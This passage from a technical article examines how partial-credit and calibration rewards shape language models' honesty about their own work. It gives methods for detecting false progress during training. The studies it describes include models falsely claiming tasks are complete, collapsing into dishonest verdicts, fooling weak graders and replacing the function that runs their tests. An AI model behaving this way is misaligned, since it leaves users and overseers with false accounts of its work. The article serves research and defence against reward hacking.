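Whether this makes reports less honest depends on which attempts report honestly. In the earlier example, four programs pass ten, eight, four and two tests. Suppose one of the three failed attempts admits that tests still fail, and the other three attempts claim success. The sum of the advantages of the attempts that claim success roughly measures how strongly training reinforces that claim.

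| Program that admits failure | Binary reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 8 tests | +0.25 | −0.2 |
| Passes 4 tests | +0.25 | +0.2 |
| Passes 2 tests | +0.25 | +0.4 |

The binary reward favours claiming success in every row, because a model can honestly admit failure only when its attempt has failed. Rewarding the pass rate can favour honesty if the model admits the faults in its best failed programs rather than its worst. If it does the reverse, the pass rate favours claiming success more strongly than the binary reward does.

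When every attempt fails, only the pass-rate reward has any effect. If the best failed attempt ends with a claim that the program is complete, training makes that false claim more likely. Groups with no successful attempt are most common on the tasks where developers most want partial credit.

(The sums treat every claim of success as the same text and ignore the rest of each attempt. In a real network, the surrounding code affects which report the model learns to attach to it.)

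Shang and colleagues measured the first half of this mechanism. They showed that partial credit can keep a model giving answers that meet only one of two requirements, but they did not ask the model whether it had met both. The nearest thing to evidence on the second half is ambiguous. In *Agnostics*, the models that learned to print a fixed string often called it a "draft", which is closer to admitting the work is unfinished than to claiming success.

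OverclaimBench offers some evidence against the idea that false claims grow out of training on nearly finished work. If they did, agents should make them mostly when they have nearly finished. But Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read almost all of it. The habit might have started with near misses and spread to other work, but that assumption isn't needed to explain the results.

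The same habit could have a simpler cause, which is easy training tasks. Smyth and colleagues point out that if the tasks were easy enough for a model to do everything it reported, the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The model could learn to end every task by claiming it was complete, and the difference would appear only when users gave it longer tasks. This could happen even with an error-free binary reward.

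### Which links researchers have measured

Each explanation combines a measured effect with a step that none of these studies tested. Smyth and colleagues say that testing causes was beyond the scope of their work.

| Explanation | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence follows the expected reward | Models overestimate their success, and failed programs can pass most of their tests | Models draw on expected reward when they state their confidence |
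| Reports earn reward | Deception rates were lower in a model that OpenAI had rewarded for admitting failure | Fallible graders taught the false claims, and partial credit strengthened the lesson |
| Half-right work carries a claim of success | Partial credit can hold a model on half-right answers | The model then describes more unfinished work as finished |

To test this, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a binary reward and one with partial credit, and compare their confidence and final reports. None of the researchers above did this. Kaddour and colleagues and *EmbodiedMonitor* measured self-assessment without controlling the training. Ma and colleagues controlled the training but used only right-or-wrong rewards for the answers. The studies that compared partial credit with a binary reward, such as those by Shang and colleagues and Li and colleagues,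 counted successes but did not measure self-assessment.

In addition to their own work, both copies should rate a shared set of programs, including some that pass most of their tests. Partial credit may leave one copy with more near misses, which are harder to judge than obvious failures, so that copy could look overconfident about its own work even if its judgment had not changed. If the copy trained with partial credit gives the shared programs a higher chance of full success than the other copy does, the reward has changed its judgment. If the ratings match but that copy more often leaves known failures out of its own reports, the reward has changed its reporting.

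## Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Developers can reward models for judging their own work accurately, whatever causes them to overrate it. The model attempts a task and estimates its chance of success, and its reward is larger the closer this estimate is to the outcome. This works fairly well when answers are either right or wrong. Partial credit complicates it, because the stated confidence could refer to two different things, and some combinations of rewards give the model a reason to settle for partly correct work.

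### Correctness minus the Brier score

The best-known version is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced. The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the binary reward minus the Brier score of a single forecast. A correct answer earns 0.99 at a confidence of 90 percent and 0.75 at 50 percent. A wrong answer earns −0.81 and −0.25.

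Suppose an answer has a true chance p of being correct. Subtracting the expected Brier score from the expected binary reward gives

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the best confidence to state is p. A model that states p earns p² on average, so answers more likely to be correct still earn more. A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0, but its total reward would be 0, less than an honest attempt with any chance of success earns on average.

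But the incentive to improve is weaker on hard tasks. Raising the success rate from 10 to 20 percent adds only 0.03 to the average reward, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds 0.17. Under the binary reward, each adds 0.10. RLCR also doesn't solve the problem of groups where every attempt fails. Rewards in such a group can differ, because a wrong answer with confidence q earns −q². But the highest reward goes to the attempt with the lowest confidence, which may not be the closest to a solution.

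Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset where each answer combines facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Test and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Correct answer gets the higher confidence |
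|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 54% |
| HotpotQA, binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 50% |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Other datasets, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 54% |
| Other datasets, binary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Other datasets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 68% |

The second row shows the score a model would get if it reported 100 percent confidence in every answer. RLCR removed nearly all of that overconfidence on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by about one point. But a model with the same accuracy that assigned 62 percent confidence to every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.24, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence overall, and a smaller part from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

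The reward reduced calibration error more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. When the researchers gave that instruction to the model trained with the binary reward, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error was still just 0.09.

On maths problems, RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. A separate classifier, trained to predict which of the binary model's answers were correct, also reached 0.10. It ranked answers better than RLCR, scoring the correct answer above the incorrect one in 78 percent of pairs, compared with 67 percent for RLCR. A developer who can run a second model may not need to change the training reward.

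### Confidence rewards that pay for failing

Changing the weight of the confidence term can ruin the model. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out when a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer at stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They proved that a smooth reward encourages both honesty and effort exactly when

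f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0

at every confidence, and f is at least as large as g as the confidence approaches 0. The equation makes the true probability the best figure to state. The condition near 0 ensures that a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one given with the same confidence.

If the Brier score has weight k, a correct answer at confidence 0 earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k can be at most 1 before a correct answer can earn less than a wrong one. RLCR uses the maximum, a weight of 1. With a weight of 2, an answer that has probability p of being correct, and is reported with confidence p, earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting confidence 0.

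Logarithmic scores, another common way to grade forecasts, carry a greater risk because their penalty has no upper limit. If a correct answer scores 1 + ln(c) and a wrong one scores ln(1 − c), deliberate failure scores higher on average than an honest attempt when the success rate is below about 65 percent.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards above and below the limit. The table shows percentage accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, split by difficulty, and on the hard part of DeepMath-103K, a maths collection.

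| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 41.9 |
| With Brier score, weight 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 39.8 |
| With Brier score, weight 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| With log score, weight 1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| With log score, weight 0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 42.6 |

With a Brier weight of 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some of its final responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. The same weight did no visible harm on two other datasets, the unmodified HotpotQA and a different maths collection, so a short trial on one kind of task can miss the problem.

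The safe range is a Brier weight of no more than 1, or a log weight of about 0.19 with stated confidence limited to between 0.5 and 99.5 percent. Staying within this range removes the incentive to fail but doesn't guarantee good training. A hybrid of the Brier and log scores meets every condition, yet it still lowered accuracy on the hard maths problems to 29.2 percent.

### What partial credit changes

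Tan and colleagues assume that every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong, and leave partial credit to future work. With partial credit, confidence can be scored against the pass rate or against full success. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), a study of how to compare models' calibration, defines confidence for programming tasks as the expected share of tests passed and scores it against the actual share.

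That definition is consistent, but users usually want the probability that a program passes every test. A model whose programs always pass 80 percent of the tests would be perfectly calibrated if it reported "80 percent", even though none of its programs would fully succeed.

Scoring confidence against full success corrects the model's stated confidence but not its choice of strategy. Suppose strategy A fully succeeds on 60 percent of attempts and passes no tests on the rest, while a weaker form of strategy B always passes half the tests. The table gives the average reward when the model states the confidence that maximizes its reward and can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed. The figures are calculated from the reward formulas, not taken from experiments.

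| Reward | A | B | Confidence stated by A and B | Better paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate alone | 0.60 | 0.50 | – | A |
| Pass rate minus Brier, confidence scored against pass rate | 0.36 | 0.50 | 60%, 50% | B |
| Pass rate minus Brier, confidence scored against full success | 0.36 | 0.50 | 60%, 0% | B |
| Binary minus Brier, confidence scored against full success | 0.36 | 0 | 60%, 0% | A |

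The pass rate alone ranks these two strategies correctly, but adding a reward for honest confidence reverses the order. The Brier score penalizes uncertainty even when the model reports it honestly. A's results are unpredictable, so it loses 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while B's results never vary, so it loses nothing. If A could recognize its own failures, it would also avoid the penalty and earn 0.60. The combination is therefore most dangerous for a model that judges its own work poorly.

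The same penalty can discourage a model from finishing. Suppose an agent's program passes eight of ten tests, and one more edit has an even chance of fixing the other two and otherwise changes nothing. The reward is the pass rate minus the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence that every test passes. If the agent stops and states a confidence of 0, it earns 0.8. If it makes the edit and honestly states a confidence of 0.5, it earns 0.75 when the edit works and 0.55 when it doesn't, an average of 0.65.

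In general, when a failed attempt earns partial credit s and the chance of success is below s, trying to finish earns less on average than stopping. The condition that Tan and colleagues found for confidence near 0 suggests a remedy. A correct answer at confidence 0 earns 1 − k and a failed one earns s, so the Brier weight k should be no more than 1 − s. With partial credit of up to 0.8, k can be at most 0.2. HERO keeps rewards inside narrow bands, with wrong answers earning at most 0.05 and right ones at least 0.95, so k could be as high as 0.9.

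The simplest safe choice is to use a binary reward for correctness whenever the reward also scores the model's stated confidence. A developer who needs partial credit to get learning started can use it in a warm-up that doesn't ask the model for its confidence, then switch to RLCR.

### Separating the confidence from the answer

Another solution is to stop the two rewards from influencing the same tokens. Ma and colleagues do this in a method called DCPO. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The trainer calculates one advantage from correctness and applies it only to the tokens before the marker. It calculates another from the confidence and applies it only to the tokens after the marker, so a wrong answer can't gain from a well-judged confidence.

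They trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards. The maths figures are averages over five benchmarks, and the code figures come from version 5 of LiveCodeBench.

| Reward | Maths accuracy | Maths calibration error | Code accuracy | Code calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 57.4% | 0.372 | 32.0% | 0.393 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 26.7% | 0.231 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 31.4% | 0.223 |

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding calibration and correctness together reduces accuracy, because the two goals push an overconfident model in opposite directions. In their most striking example, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems was 40.0 percent with the binary reward and 32.8 percent with RLCR. But RLCR did better than the binary reward on three of the other four maths benchmarks when both models had to state a confidence, so the average loss was under one point. The 5.3-point loss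 on code is stronger evidence that RLCR reduces accuracy.

Other comparisons are mixed too. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters with each reward. RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on maths problems like those in training. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the larger model answered 59.9 percent correctly after binary training and 42.8 percent after RLCR, but the smaller model showed no such drop.

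DCPO can reward overconfidence. Its target for the model's confidence is a blend of the attempt's own result and the success rate of its group, and it penalizes the absolute distance from that target instead of the squared distance. Suppose the blend is half and half, the model succeeds 70 percent of the time, and it can't tell which attempts are right. The target is then 85 percent for a right answer and 35 percent for a wrong one. The model earns the most reward by always stating the more common target, 85 percent, whereas with squared distance it would do best by stating the average, 70 percent. Tan and colleagues also note that this reward doesn't necessarily encourage calibration, though DCPO had the lowest average errors in the experiments above.

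Separating the rewards for code and confidence looks well suited to partial credit. A trainer could reward the code according to its pass rate and use a squared-error reward to train the model's stated confidence to predict full success. Strategy A's code would then earn 0.60 and strategy B's 0.50, whatever confidence the model stated, and stopping early would bring no advantage. Ma and colleagues used only right-or-wrong rewards for the answers, so this remains to be tested.

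A separate reward doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence is informative. On programming tasks, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models trained with RLCR or DCPO stated only a handful of confidence values and used the same ones for right and wrong answers. The paper's alternative, CREDO, calculates confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens. Training can adjust that probability directly, without sampling a number and rewarding it.

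### Asking before and after the work

Because an early estimate judges the task and a late one judges the result, Finlay and colleagues train the two on different targets. In their method, CALIBER, the model states a confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The trainer compares the early estimate with the success rate of the whole group and the late one with the result of that particular attempt. The reward is

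correctness + format + [1 − (early − group success rate)²] + [1 − (late − correctness)²],

where format is 1 for a response that follows the required layout.

All attempts in a group shared the same target for the early estimate, so their early estimates earned nearly equal rewards and produced almost no advantage compared with the other terms. The estimates soon collapsed to a few values. Finlay and colleagues solved this by training on the early estimate alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in the smaller model and the first 100 in the larger one.

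On maths problems, the smaller model's late estimate had a calibration error of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best competing method and 0.211 after binary training. The researchers chose the best checkpoint of each model on the same problems they report, which makes all the methods look better than they are. The results on unfamiliar questions don't have this problem, and the smaller model had the lowest error on all three sets. It still greatly overestimated its accuracy on the hardest set, SimpleQA, where its error was 0.296 and its accuracy was 5 percent.

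Matching each estimate to its target seems to matter. When the researchers swapped the targets, the larger model's calibration error rose from 0.022 to 0.087 on maths and from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA. The smaller model did slightly better on maths with the targets swapped, but worse on all three sets of unfamiliar questions.

Calibration error alone is a poor test, as one rival method shows. With this method, the larger model stated its confidence only before doing the work, and its calibration error was 0.023, almost the same as with CALIBER. But correct answers had higher confidence than incorrect ones in only 51 percent of pairs, compared with 80 percent for CALIBER, because the model gave nearly the same figure every time.

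### Credit for declining to answer

A model can also admit doubt by not answering, and a reward can give partial credit for that. Most benchmarks, however, score "I don't know" as a wrong answer (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026, expanding on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Guessing therefore never scores worse than not answering, and sometimes scores better.

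One proposal gives 1 point for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, so the model should answer only when p is above t. If t is 0.75, it should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. The threshold is the same if abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), which is 3 points in this example. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the rule in the question, so that a model can guess when mistakes are harmless and hold back when they are serious.

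Researchers also train models with a scoring rule designed for evaluations, which penalizes errors but not abstentions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error, so a model gains by answering only when its chance of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ). The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help, which sets that threshold at 50 percent, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which sets it at about 99 percent. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate credit for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

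The model can learn to abstain before it learns to solve anything. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores above the average in such a group, so training makes it more likely. *KARL* (2026) found that these groups dominate what the model learns about abstaining, and that a fixed reward of 1, 0 and −1 can cause a collapse from which the model doesn't recover. Once every attempt in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and nothing pushes the model back towards answering.

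*TIAR* (2026) makes the credit for abstaining depend on difficulty. The credit ranges from 1 on a question that every attempt gets wrong to −1 on a question that every attempt gets right. It still equals the average reward for answering at a success rate of 50 percent, but training pushes the model more strongly toward abstaining below that rate and toward answering above it. On a question the model always fails, abstaining earns 2 points more than answering, instead of 1. This stronger push to abstain on questions the model can't answer now could make the early collapse worse on those it might have learned to solve.

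### When a claim is safer than an attempt

Rewarding a model for statements that nobody checks can also teach it to say false things. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave models Python functions and asked whether each function was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the function fails, and it earned r if a program confirmed the failure and nothing otherwise. Answering "correct" earned b without any check, even when the function had a bug.

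If the starting model's examples work with probability p, reporting a bug earns pr on average. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the model would stay honest when pr is greater than b. They tested this on two code models, on logic puzzles built the same way, and on school maths problems where "I don't know" was the unchecked answer. No run with pr above b ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict on at most 20 percent of the items where doing so means giving up the reward for the unchecked answer. Some runs slightly below the threshold also avoided collapse, because the model got better at finding valid evidence before it settled on the unchecked answer.

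In a control condition, the researchers rewarded bug reports at random, keeping the initial average reward the same. This reward didn't increase as the model's evidence improved, and every control run below the threshold collapsed. The initial average reward therefore doesn't fully explain why checking the evidence helps.

A larger reward for honest reports is not always better. When pr was three times b, the two code models labeled only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs as correct. When pr was twice b, they judged correct programs about as accurately as before training. In runs just above the threshold, honesty on code fell almost to zero early in training before recovering, so a developer who stopped at that point would draw the wrong conclusion.

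If the final reward has to be below the threshold, starting with a generous one helps. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained first under a generous reward and then under a lower one stayed at least 67 percent honest in three runs. Models trained under the lower reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent, then recovered to at most 47 percent.

This is the clearest controlled evidence here that a reward can teach models to give false verdicts, and it suggests that the models misreport rather than misjudge. On one set of logic puzzles, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning. The classifier could still recover the true answer from the activations after the model's honesty collapsed. But the models were judging programs and puzzles that the researchers supplied, not their own work, and they were rewarded for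 an unchecked claim rather than for passing some of the tests. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a pass-rate reward makes a model overrate itself.

### Rewarding an honest account of the work

A written critique can show a user what is wrong with an answer, which a confidence figure can't. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to write a proof and then a critique of it, and rewarded both. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version of the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws in them. The paper doesn't compare that version with a model trained on a binary reward, so partial credit may not have contributed to the habit.

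The verifier, also a language model, gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The proof writer gives itself a grade on the same scale. For a response in the right format, the reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is the verifier's grade, s′ is the model's own grade, and m is a score for whether the critique describes real problems. Without m, a model could give itself the right grade and invent the reasons. The table assumes m is 1.

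| Verifier's grade | Model says 1 | Model says 0.5 | Model says 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Admitting a minor error adds 0.12 to the reward, and admitting a fatal one adds 0.24. The self-assessment has too little weight for honesty to lift a half-right proof above a correct one, or a fatally flawed proof above a half-right one. The model therefore has no incentive to fail any single proof deliberately.

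The protection doesn't extend to the choice between strategies. A model that writes a perfect proof 60 percent of the time and a worthless one otherwise, and can't distinguish them, earns at most 0.60. A model that always writes a half-right proof and rates it as half right earns 0.62, although its proofs average only 0.5. If the first model learned to recognize its failures, it would earn about 0.70. The reward therefore gives it a strong incentive to check its work, if it can.

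The trained model seems to judge its own proofs well. Shao and colleagues had it write and refine 32 proofs per problem on a set of olympiad-level problems, and the proofs it graded highest scored much better than the average. With a large amount of computation, the model also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it typically identified the real faults in proofs it couldn't complete. However, the researchers report no run without the self-assessment reward, so its contribution is unknown. Also, because the model learns to predict the verifier's grade, it will miss any kind of error the verifier misses.

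*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a method that rewards a model's report on its work separately from the work itself. The model first answers the user. It is then asked for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting to a shortcut.

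OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. That figure appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model had broken instructions in 40 percent of responses, it would have failed to confess one violation in nine.

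In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, and their true quality fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that when the truth carries no penalty, telling it is usually easier than inventing a story that survives inspection.

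A developer who wants to keep partial credit can add confessions without changing the reward for the work. Confessions don't stop the model from writing half-right programs or claiming success in the message the user sees. They also depend on how accurately the model can assess what it did. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't detected. This reward could lead an agent to admit that it skipped a file, but not that its patch is broken if it has judged that the patch works.

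## Checking a training run for false progress

Under partial credit, the average reward can rise or hold steady while the model gets worse at its task. A search agent in *What Broke & Why* earned credit for correct answers and for good habits, such as basing its answer on the passages it had found. Between steps 500 and 1,000, its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent, but its reward at step 1,000 was about 0.50. Verma fixed the reward by multiplying the credit for habits by a factor that is 0 when the answer is wrong.

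### Before training: score outputs that do no work

The first check is to run the reward on an empty program, a program that prints a fixed string, and a copy of the example in the prompt. For a coding agent, the check should also include the project with nothing changed. All of these should earn about zero, but often they don't. If a project has 100 old tests and 12 new ones, and the reward is the share of all tests passed, an agent that changes nothing earns 0.89.

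The full reward in *SecureCodeRL* gives 60 percent of the weight to its staged score for running code and 40 percent to a scan for security flaws. A program that prints "0" gets a staged score of 0.6 and passes the scan, so its reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76, even though it solves nothing. An empty file runs without error and contains no security flaws, so its reward is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64.

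In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model in 147 environments and had to fix the rewards in 16 of them because constant or copied answers received credit. One task was to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. Printing "error" for every input earned 75 percent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that figure.

The reward has to subtract the trivial output's score and give 0 to any output that scores no better, so that a fixed string no longer scores higher than a serious attempt that crashes. Subtraction alone doesn't solve the problem, because GRPO subtracts the group's average, which cancels any constant taken from every reward.

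When a program must accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones, Zarov and colleagues recommend this score:

share of valid inputs accepted + share of invalid inputs rejected − 1.

A program that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and one that flips a coin averages 0. One environment had instead multiplied the two shares, which gives the coin flip an average of 0.25. In a simulation, random guessing scored eight times as high there as a partial but genuine implementation.

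Graders also need to be tested against deliberate cheats. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, releases a grader only if it gives every honest solution 1 and every scripted cheat 0. Most of the 40 cheats complete the task correctly but add one violation, so a score of 0 means the grader caught that violation. *StoreBench* (2026), a simulated shop run by agents, adds a permanent test for each exploit its developers find. A script that replays the known exploits scores 0.04 on average, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for honest baselines.

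### Before training: compare reward with the effort of repair

A reward can pass these tests and still rank failures badly, as the pass rate did with the slow and the fixable programs for the grid problem. Checking for this requires two failed attempts with different rewards from each of about 85 tasks. Each pair must come from a single task because GRPO compares attempts only within a task.

A developer can check whether partial credit favors programs that are closer to correct by having a programmer or a stronger model repair each attempt with as few changes as possible, without seeing the scores. The developer then compares pairs of attempts and counts how often the one with the higher reward needed the smaller repair. A reward unrelated to repair size would get half the pairs right. With 85 pairs, there is about an 80 percent chance of detecting a reward that gets 65 percent right. If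 the result is close to half, partial credit will reinforce programs that need large repairs about as often as those that need small ones, and the developer should change the tests or use a binary reward.

### During training: four plots

The plots below require a log of every attempt's text and every component of its reward. Verma also records the reward code's version so that old attempts can be rescored after a change.

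| Plot | When the model is learning | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Full success and average partial credit, as separate lines | Both rise, or success follows after a delay | Partial credit rises while success stays flat or falls |
| Share of total reward that comes from failed attempts | Falls | Stays level or rises |
| pass@k with k of 64 or more | Rises or holds | Falls while pass@1 holds |
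| Output length or number of steps | Changes gradually | Grows or shrinks sharply without more successes |

Developers have to measure full success on held-out tasks, using a check that plays no part in the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment with a faulty grader. During training, the share of answers the grader accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The same thing happened in all five runs.

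A short flat stretch is weak evidence that a model has stopped improving. In Verma's runs, measured results trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, and the plateau in DELTA lasted about 450 steps.

Average rewards from two different formulas can't be compared at all. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained a model on school maths with a nearly binary reward and with one that also gave credit for close answers, fluent text and signs of reasoning. The second reward averaged 0.589 and the first 0.287, but accuracy was 28 percent with the second and 40 percent with the first. The log of components showed the easy ones rising quickly while correctness hardly improved. (With one run per reward and 100 test problems, chance alone would produce an accuracy gap that large about 7 percent of the time.)

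**The share of reward from failed attempts** should fall as successes become common. In a related plot, *VeriGate* (2026) tracks how many wrong answers receive a high reward. It reports that when a process reward model's score was the whole reward, the score climbed rapidly while correctness stayed almost flat.

**pass@k** at large k measures how many tasks remain within the model's reach. To estimate it, draw n attempts at a task, with n at least k, and count the successes, c. The estimate is

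1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Two successes in 128 attempts give a pass@64 of 75 percent. Single attempts can hide a difference between methods. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), ordinary GRPO had the higher pass@1 in two of three pairs of runs, but a modified version was ahead by 2.3 to 4.4 points at pass@256 in all three.

One of Verma's models gained about two points at pass@1 but lost about three at pass@64. Binary rewards can narrow a model in the same way, so a fall in pass@k doesn't prove that partial credit caused it. A short run with binary rewards from the same starting model provides a comparison.

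**Response length** can increase or decrease when progress is false. Policies have padded solutions with extra steps to collect step credit, and have guessed early to save space. In one run in *Steering RL Training*, responses grew far longer than in other runs, and a judge model that was less accurate on long responses missed cheating.

Zarov and colleagues add a check that takes almost no effort. They look for many attempts with exactly the same score, which usually indicate a constant answer. They also reconstruct the three best-scoring attempts in each environment to see what the submitted work does.

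These checks require a large enough test set. At a success rate near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 16 points either way with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that pass@1 scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points when only the evaluation's random seed changed, with the largest variation on small test sets.

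### An invented log

Suppose a developer trains a model on programming tasks with the pass rate as the reward. Every 200 steps, the developer tests it on 300 held-out tasks, with 128 attempts at each.

| | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Full success | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average pass rate of failed attempts | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
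| Share of reward from failed attempts | 88% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| pass@64 | 41% | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Median program length, in lines | 48 | 41 | 30 | 24 |
| Failed attempts with the most common score | 6% | 14% | 27% | 38% |

Throughout the run, 5 percent of attempts fully succeed and earn a reward of 1, which adds 0.05 to the mean reward. Failed attempts add the other 0.35 at the start and 0.60 at the end, so they account for the entire rise.

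This is worse than a stall because pass@64 has fallen. The model still succeeds on 5 percent of attempts, but those successes now come from about half as many tasks. Its programs are also half as long, and more than a third of the failures share one score, which suggests a common shortcut. The developer should read about twenty of the failures with that score. If most handle the ordinary inputs and return a default value for the rest, the model has learned a strategy that never fully succeeds.

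Training should then restart from step 0, since the later checkpoints can solve fewer tasks. The starting model already succeeded on 5 percent of attempts, so a binary reward with larger groups is the natural choice.

The first two rows alone are also consistent with a useful warm-up. If pass@64 had risen from 41 to 60 percent, partial credit would have been bringing new tasks within reach, and the developer could switch to a binary reward from step 600. A test of only 100 attempts would be too small to show that success was flat, because five successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2 to 11 percent.

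### After training: hidden tests, confidence and reports

The finished model needs to be checked with tests that had no influence on its reward. *Steering RL Training* gave Qwen3-4B programming problems with a loophole that let a program replace the function that ran its tests, and kept the full set of tests separate. After training, 79 percent of the model's responses failed those tests and passed only the model's own replacement. The model did this even when the function had a different name, so it had not simply memorized one name.

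Hidden tests can be wrong too, so it helps to run a known correct solution through them first. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems, and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions.

The next check is to ask the model for the probability that its program passes every hidden test and, in a separate conversation, what share of the tests it expects to pass. If the two answers are nearly equal for programs that pass most of their tests, the model is probably treating partial success as full success.

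A final check is to compare the model's reports with the record of its work. Ghosh makes this easy to automate by requiring the report to include a line that names the last test command and gives the result as "passed" or "failed". A program compares the line with a log the model can't edit. In one task, a faulty test fails even for correct code, so the honest report is always "failed".

Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 0 on all three attempts at an earlier version of that task, but two of its reports truthfully gave the result as "failed". A single score for both the work and the honesty of the report would have hidden this. The useful figure is the share of failed attempts whose reports claim success despite contrary evidence in the log.

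### The missing experiment

These checks can show that a model overclaims, but not whether partial credit caused it. Testing that requires training the same starting model on the same tasks with each of four versions of the reward.

| | Final report not graded | Final report graded |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 | Average of that score and a grader's yes or no (1 or 0) on whether the job is complete |
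| Partial credit | Pass rate | Average of the pass rate and a grader's estimate of how much is complete |

The grader should read only the report, since the aim is to find out what a model learns from a grader it can fool. The tasks should be ones the starting model sometimes solves, or a model trained with binary rewards may learn nothing.

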